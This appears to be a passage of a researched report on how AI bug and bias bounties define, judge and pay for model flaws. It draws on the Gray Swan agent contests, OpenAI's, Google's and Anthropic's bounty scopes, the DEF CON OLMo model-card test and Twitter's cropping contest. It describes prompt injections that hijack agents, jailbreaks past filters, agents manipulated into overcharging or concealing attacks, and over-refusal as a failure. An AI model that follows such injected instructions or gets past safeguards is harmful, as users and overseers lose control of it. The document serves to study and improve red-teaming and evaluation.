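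One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 for boundaries. In an interview, the psychiatrist explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, which hardly any responses did. A quality filter might well have flagged such uniform scores as careless. A colleague was satisfied if the response didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that this colleague gave a 4.

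Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces a number that reflects nobody's clinical judgement. Their study had only three raters, so it can't show how common each view is among psychiatrists, but it does show that training raters on a shared rubric may not resolve their main disagreement. Writing either psychiatrist's standard into the rubric would probably improve agreement a lot, but somebody would first have to choose between the two standards. That choice would matter most where mistakes are most dangerous, because the psychiatrists disagreed more about responses involving suicide than about those involving ADHD.

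### How reliable are automated judges?

Large contests receive too many entries for people to read, so organisers use automated judges, which are models or programs that decide whether an output counts as a violation. Their reported accuracy ranges from excellent to useless.

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) reports one of the better results, with the majority verdict of five models matching that of three people on 92.2% of 500 samples. In *SARSteer* (2025), a single model agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 samples. The model judge made 43 false alarms and 3 misses. The subject matter triggered all 43 false alarms, in which the tested model had refused the request and then said something harmless about the topic, such as why the request was dangerous.

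Overly strict automated judges seem to be common. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people checked 76 outputs that an automated judge had called unsafe and 76 that it had called safe. Each person overturned between 5 and 15 of the "unsafe" verdicts but no more than 3 of the "safe" ones. A bounty that relied on such a judge would pay for some reports that don't show a flaw.

Agreement was lower in *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), where automated judges agreed with people only 62% to 71% of the time, and less than 60% of the time on self-harm. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same study found that adding an apology to the start of an answer could shift the judges' preferences by up to 98%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are better at spotting explicit material such as violence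 than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Results also depend on which model is the judge, since any two of the models compared in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of samples, even when they came from the same family.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides the most pessimistic evidence. It tested five methods of getting harmful answers, including simply asking, on four open-weight models. An automated judge picked out the outputs that looked harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these. They considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The study then tested four other automated judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. On average, these judges were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

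The judges' accuracy also depended on which model had written the output. When the researchers made harmful requests directly, one judge was right 45% of the time about a small Llama model's answers and 58% of the time about a larger Gemma model's. An organiser who validates a judge on one model can't assume it will work on another. Combining judges helped little, because on some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

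Much of the gap between a judge that is right 92% of the time and one that does barely better than chance comes from which outputs they had to judge. An ordinary sample contains many plain refusals and other easy cases, whereas the audit included only outputs that another judge had already labelled harmful, rightly or wrongly. The four judges tested in the audit also date from 2024, and stronger models may do better.

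But a bounty's reports resemble the audit's sample more than the ordinary one. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Submitters make 10,000 attempts, of which 100 produce something harmful. The judge flags 95 of those, along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless outputs, so only 16% of the flagged outputs are harmful. If submitters can see the verdicts and send in only the flagged outputs, the organiser receives mostly false alarms, even if nobody deliberately exploits the judge's mistakes.

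Researchers who compare models can tolerate some of this noise. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairs of automated judges had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66, but the overall trends were broadly the same whichever judge the researchers used. A bounty pays for individual reports, so the noise doesn't average out. Bounties can still use one remedy from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which is to collect several flagged outputs for the same kind of request instead of stopping at the first. This would also provide some evidence that the failure is systematic.

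### How live contests decide who wins

Gray Swan, a US security company, runs the Arena, a platform where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. In spring 2025 it held a contest with the UK AI Security Institute that drew nearly 2,000 participants and produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with a specific thing the agent must not do, so the organisers mostly avoided asking anyone whether an output was harmful in general. A program could check for forbidden actions, such as overwriting another user's records. For forbidden text, three models voted on whether the output met written criteria. Participants whose entries failed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK institute.

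Specific rules still left room for argument. In one scenario the agent was not allowed to speak French, and a participant got it to repeat the French word "week-end" 100 times, which satisfied the minimum length. Another scenario required the agent to overcharge for insulin while knowing that this was wrong. Some participants persuaded it that the higher price was legitimate, so their entries didn't meet this requirement, but the automated judges accepted them. The appeals process didn't catch these errors because participants had no reason to appeal decisions in their favour. The organisers concluded that they needed stronger judges, more testing in advance, and examples of entries that meet the letter of the rules but not the spirit.

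The contest also paid $10,000 of its $171,800 prize pool for reports of agents refusing harmless requests, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* page. If a program pays only for reports of harmful compliance, the developer can easily fix the reported flaws by making the model refuse more.

Gray Swan relied even more on programs in a later contest about hidden instructions in the emails, files and web pages that agents read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 39 of the 41 scenarios included a program that checked the agent's actions, while the other two relied on a model's judgement alone. In 32 of those 39, a model also scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. An entry needed to score above 7 on every criterion. The organisers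 chose that threshold based on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 contest, also about hidden instructions, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the company had redesigned its platform because its customers now deploy agents more than chatbots. Participants need more technical skill as a result, but judging should be easier, because it is simpler to establish that an agent deleted a calendar than that a paragraph was harmful.

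Other organisers keep more discretion. The rules of GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* let the organiser change the judging criteria at any time without notice, and its decisions are final. That protects GSMA against entries like the French one, but participants can't be sure which criteria their entries will be judged by.

### Defining the concept before measuring it

The US standards agency NIST has tried both vague and specific targets. In October 2024 it ran a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, in which participants attacked several AI systems and classified what they found using NIST's list of AI risks. NIST never published the report on the exercise. Will Knight described the report in *Wired* in August 2025 and wrote that some of the risk categories were too poorly defined to be useful in practice.

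NIST's pilot of a testing program called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) used invented scenarios with much clearer rules. In one, a chatbot was supposed to discuss television series without revealing spoilers, which people can recognise without a theory of harm. The scenario stands in for the more serious problem of whether a system can protect information it isn't supposed to share.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Hanna Wallach and colleagues set out a general method drawn from measurement theory in the social sciences. Evaluators start with the background concept, the loose collection of meanings people attach to a word such as "harmful". They turn this into an explicit definition, called the systematised concept, before choosing an instrument, such as a rubric or an automated judge, to produce measurements. In practice,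 evaluators often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves the definition implicit in the scoring.

Separating the steps helps show where a disagreement comes from. The two psychiatrists defined good boundaries differently, so a better rating scale would not have reconciled them. The automated judge flagged refusals, which people could agree were safe, so the fault was in the judge and a better one might fix it. An organiser who can't tell these cases apart may spend money on more raters when they need to decide what to pay for.

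An explicit definition can still be a poor one. A chatbot that keeps every spoiler secret might still leak medical records, since the two tasks differ in more than their seriousness. Programs that check an agent's actions are similarly limited, because they cover only the actions that someone thought to forbid. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming already concentrates on faults in individual models and neglects problems that arise when models interact with users and their surroundings. Narrow, easily checked targets could worsen this imbalance.

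The third psychiatrist gave the example of a response that looks safe but is so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't look for help again. That response would pass a clear rubric that required only a reminder that the chatbot is an AI and a suggestion to see a professional. Someone would need to know what the user did next to see that it had failed, and a submitter who has only the text of the conversation can't report that.

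## Can the developer's own documents define the flaw?

An organiser who can't settle what counts as harmful could instead hold the developer to its own published documents. Companies that run bounties publish scope lists. Many developers also publish a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, measured performance and limits, and a few publish long statements of how their models should behave. If one of these documents defined a flaw precisely enough, an adjudicator would only have to compare the model's behaviour with that definition.

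### What the large developers pay for

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, excluded model safety issues. The company asked people to report those issues through a separate form because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

In March 2026 the company opened its Safety Bug Bounty to some of these issues. Much of the list in OpenAI (2026) concerns agents. Submitters can earn a reward for demonstrating prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The company also pays for reports of agents taking forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website, models revealing proprietary information about their reasoning, and ways around account controls such as bans.

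OpenAI treats jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model past its safeguards, as out of scope. Its examples are a model using rude language or returning information that is easy to find with a search engine. But it occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to join.

OpenAI may reward reports outside the listed categories case by case if the flaw leads directly to user harm and OpenAI could fix it in discrete steps. The second condition turns the objection from 2023 into an entry requirement. A report that ChatGPT marks down women's job applications fits none of the listed categories, so its submitter would have to propose a discrete fix, and gaps between groups rarely have one.

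To exclude single bad outputs, OpenAI requires that a hijacking attack work at least 50% of the time. That is clearer than asking for a "systematic" failure, but the announcement doesn't say how many attempts to make. Suppose staff try each attack ten times. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one that works 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. A hundred attempts would make both mistakes rare. The threshold also doesn't account for how many people an attack can reach. An attack that works 10% of the time would fail the test, yet it would hijack about 100,000 of every million agents exposed to it.

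Google draws a similar line. Its first scope table for AI, published on its security blog (Google 2023), excluded harmful answers already available online and complaints that a product had reproduced copyrighted material. In October 2025 it opened a separate AI program with rewards of up to $30,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that two Google managers admitted the scope of the earlier AI rewards "wasn't always clear".

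Google's new program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", according to SecurityWeek. Google still wants reports of these problems but thinks a bounty is the wrong format for disputes about content. Longpre and colleagues, who checked Google's reporting form in January 2026, describe the rules slightly differently. They found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts all except content violations, which it sends elsewhere. The rules probably depend on what the attack achieves, so a prompt that alters someone's account would be in scope, but one that produces an offensive paragraph would not.

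Google has given other reasons for excluding jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, quotes Google's view that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The session argument comes from security, where an attack usually needs a victim other than the attacker. It works well enough for rude jokes but is less convincing for dangerous instructions, whose eventual victims may never have used the product.

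Anthropic has paid for some of the jailbreaks that OpenAI and Google exclude from their public programs. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, according to Tom Quinn of the technology site Digit. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many different requests, so any valid report of one shows a systematic failure. However, Longpre and colleagues describe Anthropic's model safety bounty as invitation-only, while the company's public form is for security vulnerabilities.

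In 2024, Microsoft excluded prompt injections unless they reached other users' privileged information, according to Cattell and colleagues. By August 2025, it had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor that Piao and colleagues tracked, mostly to change how it evaluated and priced reports. It also publishes a table of severity ratings for common AI vulnerabilities.

### Reasons for leaving flaws out

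Only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies put each kind of problem in or out of scope.

| Kind of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
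| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies agree about problems that resemble ordinary security holes. They also protect their own property, since a copied model costs the developer money. They are almost evenly split on harmful output. The travel company Priceline, for example, considers AI reports case by case and pays if someone could exploit the problem "in a meaningful way".

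When explaining why they exclude reports, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said nobody could reproduce it reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch it. Of these reasons, only the second implies that there is no flaw. A vendor that gives one of the others may accept that its model did something wrong and still decline to pay.

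A scope list is therefore a poor definition of a flaw, although it describes well what a company will pay for. It is also a poor guide to which flaws hurt people. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned content safety.

Longpre and colleagues found the same narrowness when they compared 12 reporting systems for *FLARE-AI*. Four of the forms belonged to developers, and each covered only that developer's products. Three accepted only vulnerabilities, and the fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, accepted safety incidents. Three public databases, including the AI Incident Database, accepted reports about any company's system, covering everything from latent hazards to harm that had already happened. The comparison used OpenAI's forms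 from before the Safety Bug Bounty, so OpenAI's coverage is now somewhat wider.

The FLARE-AI reporting system accepts every kind of flaw. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the process stops and the form directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. When the reporter names a product, the form links to that developer's policies so the reporter can identify one the model may have violated. The form then produces a standard file that the reporter can send to several developers and databases at once.

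Sending the same file to several companies should spare people from filling in a separate form for each one. The designers tested prototypes with security researchers who were reporting real flaws. But each company that receives the file still applies its own scope list, so a report about biased hiring scores would reach more companies but be no more likely to earn money.

### Security pays far more

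OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The Safety Bug Bounty opened with a maximum of $7,500. To earn the maximum, a submitter has to show a severe and consistently reproducible problem and recommend a fix (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*).

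Bias bounties pay even less. Among the five programs that Kucenko and colleagues found, the largest total prize pool was $24,000. OpenAI's new maximum for one exceptional report, $172,000, is about seven times that. Few people will ever collect the maximum, but even the usual ceiling of $30,000 for a critical vulnerability is more than the entire prize pool of any of the bias programs.

Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public prices for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most traditional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. Companies pay well when an AI problem threatens security, so the gap isn't a penalty for working on AI. Someone who can both find security vulnerabilities and measure error rates therefore has little financial reason to spend a month on error rates.

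### Judging a model by its own model card

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed using the model card to determine what counts as a flaw, whether or not anyone pays for reports. Under their framework, coordinated flaw disclosure, a flaw is unexpected behaviour outside the model's declared intent and scope. The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another, whereas security uses one definition of a vulnerability for every product.

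The card's section on intent sets out what the model is for and how well it should perform. The section on scope covers the model's limits, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. A submitter sends in examples of the model's behaviour and explains how they contradict the card. The developer checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and contrary to the intent. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data, and a submitter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel. If the developer accepts the report, it should keep the examples and rerun them on later versions, because a fixed flaw can return.

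Whether the developer's documents can define a flaw depends on how precisely they are written. Cattell and colleagues offer a sample statement for an image generator that is "free of demographic bias", a phrase that would reopen disputes about fairness metrics. Their sample for a malware detector is much more useful because it gives a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10% for each customer with more than 100 devices. If such a customer scanned 100,000 harmless files, the detector should flag about 100 of them, so a count of 500 would be strong evidence of a flaw.

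The hiring company could have avoided much of its argument with the submitter in the same way. Her sample showed an 8-point gap in miss rates, but shortlisted men and women were equally likely to be qualified. The outcome of her report would then have depended on which sentence the company put in its card.

| Statement in the model card | Is the 8-point gap in miss rates a flaw? |
|---|---|
| "The model treats men and women fairly." | Disputed, because the two sides use different metrics |
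| "Shortlisted men and women are equally likely to be qualified." | No |
| "Miss rates for men and women differ by no more than 3 points." | Yes, if the sample is large enough |
| "We have not tested for differences between men and women." | No, because the company promised nothing |

Even the statement about miss rates needs a minimum sample size. Her 800 applications were too few to rule out a true gap within the 3 points allowed. Ten times as many in the same proportions would have shown that the company had broken its promise. Cattell and colleagues recognise that, strictly, a card with no tolerance would make any gap a violation. They expect a panel might still reject a report if the error was within industry standards, but most uses of AI don't yet have such standards.

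### The test at DEF CON

In August 2024, the organisers of Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference, tried this framework on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit. They deliberately filled the model card with claims that no model could meet. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and a companion model, WildGuard, would filter out harmful requests and answers.

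Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports. A report earned money if it showed that the model's public documentation needed to change. The judges, whom McGregor and colleagues call the vendor panel, came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation that helped run OLMo's safety program. They awarded $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, or about $15 per participant.

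Participants received little guidance beyond a rubric with three criteria. Significance meant the problem was important, evidence meant the data supported the claim, and consistency meant the behaviour violated the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could run a hundred prompts and report only the five that failed. These records helped the panel, whose spot checks found several reports that didn't match their own data. But submitters couldn't label each answer as safe or unsafe in the software, and McGregor and colleagues think adding such labels would have improved the reports more than any other change.

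Most reports failed at the first layer of review because the panel considered the flaw insignificant. Typically, someone had found a single prompt that produced a harmful answer, a kind of failure the developers already knew about. One working attack is often enough in a security bounty, but this panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure, which many hackers had never had to produce.

On the first day, the panel introduced two rewards to keep people interested: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce single-prompt jailbreaks, and the panel received a large number of reports. At the end of the day, it announced that jailbreaks would no longer qualify for the $50 reward and would have to demonstrate a more general failure, at the $500 level.

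McGregor and colleagues follow one participant, a security engineer, through these changes. He was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, encouraged when it began paying $50, and frustrated again when it stopped accepting jailbreaks at that price. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to show systematic failures, and he won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

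McGregor and colleagues conclude that the engineer would have given up without the small payments and would not have improved without the higher standard. They recommend keeping a small reward for single examples but limiting how many people can claim. One engineer's experience is weak evidence for a payment scheme, especially since he could also get hours of personal coaching. The organisers doubt the event would have succeeded without such help, which would be expensive to provide in an open online program.

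The panel still had to judge whether content was harmful despite having the model card, because most reports claimed that someone had got harmful content past WildGuard. The answer sometimes depended on the user's purpose and sometimes on the country. Depictions of religious figures, for example, can be illegal in one country and celebrated in another. The card had told participants that the filter should stop harmful content, so the panel faced the same disagreements about harm that human raters have.

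While processing reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected the filter incorrectly. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system should have inserted a fixed refusal. Instead it passed the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow. Participants couldn't see this arrangement, and it made jailbreaks easier. Many of the reports therefore reflected the organisers' mistake.

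Such reports are still valid, because a user would have received the same harmful answers. But they show that a card for OLMo or WildGuard alone is the wrong standard. Cattell and colleagues had anticipated this problem and asked for documentation of the whole system. A language model might produce hate speech that the product built on it blocks, so a submitter needs to know whether the developer is describing the model or the product.

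### Repairing the card instead of the model

Another participant, a policy researcher, ignored the filter and tested the card's broad claim about common uses. Many people ask language models for legal advice, so the card seemed to cover it. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or made up. The panel accepted the report and added a sentence to the card ruling out legal advice.

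This is how coordinated flaw disclosure is meant to work. The researcher only had to show a gap between what the developer had promised and what the model did, not prove that bad legal advice is harmful or that the error rate was above some threshold. The panel was also bound by that written promise, so it could not dismiss the report on the grounds that everyone knows language models make mistakes.

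But OLMo still gave legal advice afterwards. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new sentence makes responsible users much less likely to repeat incidents like those of the lawyers who filed invented cases. That is plausible for a software company deciding whether to build a legal product on OLMo, since its engineers might read the card, but much less plausible for a member of the public in a dispute with a landlord. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in another document, which the participants never saw.

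When a model can't do a job safely and nobody knows how to improve it, it is right to warn people with a disclaimer. But a disclaimer costs much less than retraining and closes the report just as effectively. The hiring company could respond to its submitter by announcing that the model is unsuitable for comparing men with women, then keep selling it to employers who use it for that purpose.

A company that had to pay for every broken promise would have a reason to promise less. We can learn little about this temptation from the DEF CON test, because OLMo's card was deliberately boastful and a nonprofit was paying from a small fixed pool. Cattell and colleagues point out that Mistral, a French developer, released a model with a card too sparse for their process. Mistral had a respectable reason, since it intended other developers to adapt the model and build it into their own systems. But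 whatever the reason for a sparse card, bounty participants would have almost nothing to report against.

Commercial pressure works in the other direction to some extent. A company can't easily advertise a hiring model as fair and disclaim fairness in its model card, at least if the organiser treats advertising as part of the documentation. There is some basis for treating it that way, since Cattell and colleagues accept that people generally learn a product's intent from its descriptions. *FLARE-AI*'s wider definition of a flaw includes violations of an implicit policy, so a submitter could also argue from how the company presents its product.

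Cattell and colleagues also propose a "common use" clause. Once a certain percentage of users, or a certain number of deployments, rely on a model for some purpose, that purpose would come into scope even if the developer never intended it. For example, if a large share of a company's customers asked its model for legal advice, the company couldn't dismiss reports about that advice as out of scope. The developer would review usage annually, twice a year or quarterly, and a central body might eventually keep a shared list of common uses.

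The clause has two weaknesses. Only the developer of a hosted model knows what people use it for, so outsiders can't check whether a use has passed the threshold. And when a common use falls outside the stated intent, the panel has to judge how severe and widespread the harm is before deciding what to do. The model card was supposed to replace that judgement, but it may be unavoidable, because a text written by the developer can't by itself protect people the developer chose not to mention.

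Two simpler rules would help in any bounty. The organiser should judge each report by the version of the card that was public at the time of submission, so that a later disclaimer can't cancel the reward. And a disclaimer should count as a repair only if the model behaves accordingly. If the card rules out legal advice but the model still gives it, the flaw remains, and the next submitter should be able to report it.

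### Listing forbidden uses or permitted ones

The legal-advice report illustrates what McGregor and colleagues call denylisting, in which the developer releases a model for general use and forbids particular uses as people discover they are unsafe. The alternative is allowlisting, in which the developer lists the uses it supports and everyone assumes the rest are unsupported. Safety engineers tend to use allowlisting. They build a "safety case", a body of evidence that a system is safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

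A denylist leaves submitters much more to find. They can challenge any common use that the developer hasn't ruled out, including uses that nobody at the company had thought about. That suits a bounty, whose main advantage over internal testing is that outsiders think of different things. But someone has to discover each unsafe use before it goes on the list, and by then it may already have harmed people.

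An allowlist puts more of the work on the developer, which has to produce evidence for every use it wants to claim. Reports should be easier to judge, because each listed use can have its own performance figures. If the hiring company listed "ranking applications for warehouse jobs in the US" and gave miss rates for men and women, a submitter would know what to test. But she would have no claim if the model failed on applications for nursing jobs, even if employers were using it for them.

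Allowlists suit general-purpose chatbots poorly, because developers sell these chatbots for their generality. A list of approved uses would not stop people from asking about other things, such as a rash. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that allowlisting doesn't prevent misuse and think the best solution is probably a mixture. They advise organisations that lack the expertise to judge reports about some use, such as medicine, to consider forbidding that use and training the model to refuse it.

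This would make adjudication easier, since recognising a refusal takes less expertise than assessing a diagnosis. But it could also make the model worse. If the model refused every medical question, the developer would not have to pay doctors to judge reports, but people with nowhere else to ask would get no answer. An organiser can reduce this risk by also paying for reports of unnecessary refusals, as the Gray Swan contest did.

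### Behaviour specifications as a standard

Some developers publish much longer statements of how their models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These seem more promising than model cards because they deal with behaviour directly, including honesty and the handling of dangerous requests. A submitter could quote a passage and show that the model had violated it.

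However, Cattell and colleagues want a statement of intent to include both a description of the system's purpose and as many precise performance measures as possible. A behaviour specification mainly supplies the description. A reader might learn from it that the model should treat people fairly or avoid helping criminals, but not how often the developer expects it to fail or how to measure that. This is closer to "free of demographic bias" than to the 10% miss rate in the malware example.

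More detail doesn't necessarily solve this. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which has an intricate rulebook for removing hate speech, spam and harassment, and applies it with models and human reviewers. An outsider who finds a post that the rules forbid still can't tell whether the system is faulty or has made one of the mistakes expected at Facebook's scale, because the rulebook defines bad decisions about individual posts but not what would make the system faulty.

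Broad principles can also conflict, so a model might break one of its developer's stated aims because it is following another. Cattell and colleagues mention a moderation system that is supposed to be politically neutral while enforcing its other policies. If supporters of one party break those policies far more often, equal enforcement produces unequal results, and either side can quote the document in its favour. A specification with a dozen such principles gives a developer a defence against many reports, unless it also ranks the principles and explains how the ranking applies to particular cases.

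A single confirmed example is enough to show that a model has broken an absolute rule, such as a developer's statement that the model must never reveal one user's messages to another. Researchers can establish the violation without measuring a failure rate across a sample. A behaviour specification can identify such intolerable failures in advance, but model cards often don't.

Bounty organisers can therefore use the absolute rules in published specifications now, and most of the rest as a starting point. To turn a general principle into something a bounty can pay for, the organiser would need to add a test, a tolerance and a minimum sample, and say which document takes precedence when two conflict. For example, the organiser would have to choose a fairness metric for "treat applicants fairly", and write a rubric for "avoid harmful content" and choose who will apply it.

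## Can a points rubric rank different kinds of harm?

An organiser who has settled what counts as a flaw may still have to compare very different kinds of flaw. One entry might show that a model demeans a small religious group, and another that it slightly disadvantages millions of people. If there is only one first prize, somebody has to decide which is worse. The organiser can use a points rubric, assigning each kind of harm a value before the contest opens and then adjusting for factors such as the number of people affected. Twitter used such a rubric for its image-cropping contest in 2021.

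### Twitter's contest

Twitter used to crop photos with a saliency model, a type of model trained on recordings of eye movements to predict where people will look first in an image. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, pointed out that the previews favoured his face over a Black colleague's, and other users began running their own tests. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Twitter's researchers then confirmed that the model tended to favour white people over Black people and women over men. The company began phasing out the model in May 2021.

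The contest was meant to find what those researchers had missed. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, anyone with an account on the bug bounty platform HackerOne could take the model and cropping code and submit an assessment (Twitter, 2021). Each entry had to include a description of the harm, code to reproduce it, and the entrant's own estimate of the entry's score.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, told Tech Brew (2021) that the rubric was the hardest part. Researchers had done a lot of work classifying harms, but she found very little that broke them into items and put a value on each. The team had about four weeks to organise the whole contest. It took advice on the rubric from Twitter's legal and risk staff and the four judges, one of whom was Twitter's head of security.

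### How the scoring worked

An entry first earned base points for the kind of harm it showed. Kucenko and colleagues report that unintentional harms, which arise from ordinary photos, earned more than intentional ones, which somebody causes with a doctored image. In both groups, denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more than reputational, psychological and economic harm. The judges then applied multipliers for:

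- damage, meaning how severe the harm was and whether the entrant had measured it along more than one axis of identity, such as race and age
- the number of users affected
- likelihood, for unintentional harms, or exploitability, for intentional ones (how little effort and skill an attack would take)
- justification, meaning how well the entrant explained why the harm mattered and chose methods to study it
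- clarity, meaning how conclusively the entry demonstrated the risk
- creativity.

Security teams usually care most about what an attacker could do. Giving more points to unintentional harm reverses that priority. The reversal seems reasonable for a model that cropped ordinary photos every day with no attacker involved.

Two entrants published their self-assessments, which include some of the actual numbers. For *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő used photos of homes around the world, labelled by family income. She joined photos from poorer and richer homes in pairs and checked which side the model chose. It tended to choose the poorer home when the photos showed floors, walls or ceilings, and the richer home when they showed small objects such as soap or spices. She suspected that the model favoured clutter, logos and shiny surfaces.

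In *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, the other entrant, mattjdavis, put words from two languages side by side. The model generally selected words in the Latin alphabet over words in other scripts, even when they were equally wide.

| | Verő | mattjdavis |
|---|---|---|
| Base points | 63 | 15 |
| Damage | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Affected users | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Likelihood | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Justification | 1.0 | 1.25 |
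| Clarity | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Sum of multipliers | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Base points × sum | 396.9 | 93 |

The multipliers come to almost the same total, but Verő's score is more than four times as high because she claimed four kinds of harm and added their points: 20 for stereotyping, 20 for under-representation, 15 for erasure and 8 for reputational harm. mattjdavis instead treated erasure as an alternative to "ex-nomination", which means treating one group as the human norm. Ex-nomination gave a separate total of 124. Adding the two totals would have produced 217 for the same finding, more than double the score in the table.

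A rule on whether one bias can earn points for several harms could have prevented this. Such a rule matters because most biases fit several descriptions. A model that crops out Arabic text arguably both erases and under-represents Arabic speakers. The judges may have corrected for such differences, but outsiders can't check because Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores.

### What won, and what Twitter did next

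Eight entries had arrived when an organiser went to bed on the last evening, and by morning there were four times as many. The team had less than 48 hours to read and grade them before the judges decided. The findings below come mainly from The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021).

| Prize | Winner | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First, $3,500 | Bogdan Kulynych | The model preferred faces that looked slim, young, light- or warm-skinned and stereotypically feminine |
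| Second, $1,000 | HALT AI, a company | It sometimes cropped out people with grey hair, dark skin or wheelchairs |
| Third, $500 | Roya Pakzad | It favoured Latin script over Arabic |
| Most innovative, $1,000 | Vincenzo di Cicco | It preferred emoji with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable, $1,000 | An anonymous entrant | Padding around an image could prevent the crop |

Kulynych generated realistic faces by computer, varied their features, and compared the model's scores. This gave him much better control than ordinary photos would have, since he could make the same face slimmer or younger.

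The organisers weren't entirely happy with the ranking. The judges disagreed with each other, and members of Twitter's team felt strongly about entries that weren't going to win. So the organisers improvised an honourable-mention category for entries that had important findings but scored too low. This was sensible, but it suggests that the people who wrote the rubric didn't fully trust its results.

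Twitter had mostly removed the cropping model by the time it published its lessons from the contest. In a ZDNet report reposted by Hi-Network, a spokesperson said the goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product". The company wanted to reward this kind of research and learn about possible harms, and it planned to use parts of the contest in its internal processes. Chowdhury told Platformer, for *How Twitter got research right*, that the contest had helped the company build a system for collecting and acting on feedback, but Twitter never ran another public bias bounty.

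So Twitter used the points to decide who got paid, but never had to use them to decide which harm to fix first. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, whom Kucenko and colleagues cite, complained that the company had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm and kept its timeline and advertising algorithms closed. Ranking the harms of those algorithms would have had much more serious consequences.

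### A severe harm to 2,000 people or a mild one to 2 million

Suppose the judges receive two entries. The first shows that the model crops photos taken outside courthouses so that witnesses look like defendants. This has happened to 2,000 people, some of whom lost their jobs. The second shows that the model slightly favors young women over older women in family photos, which affects 2 million people but does little damage to any of them.

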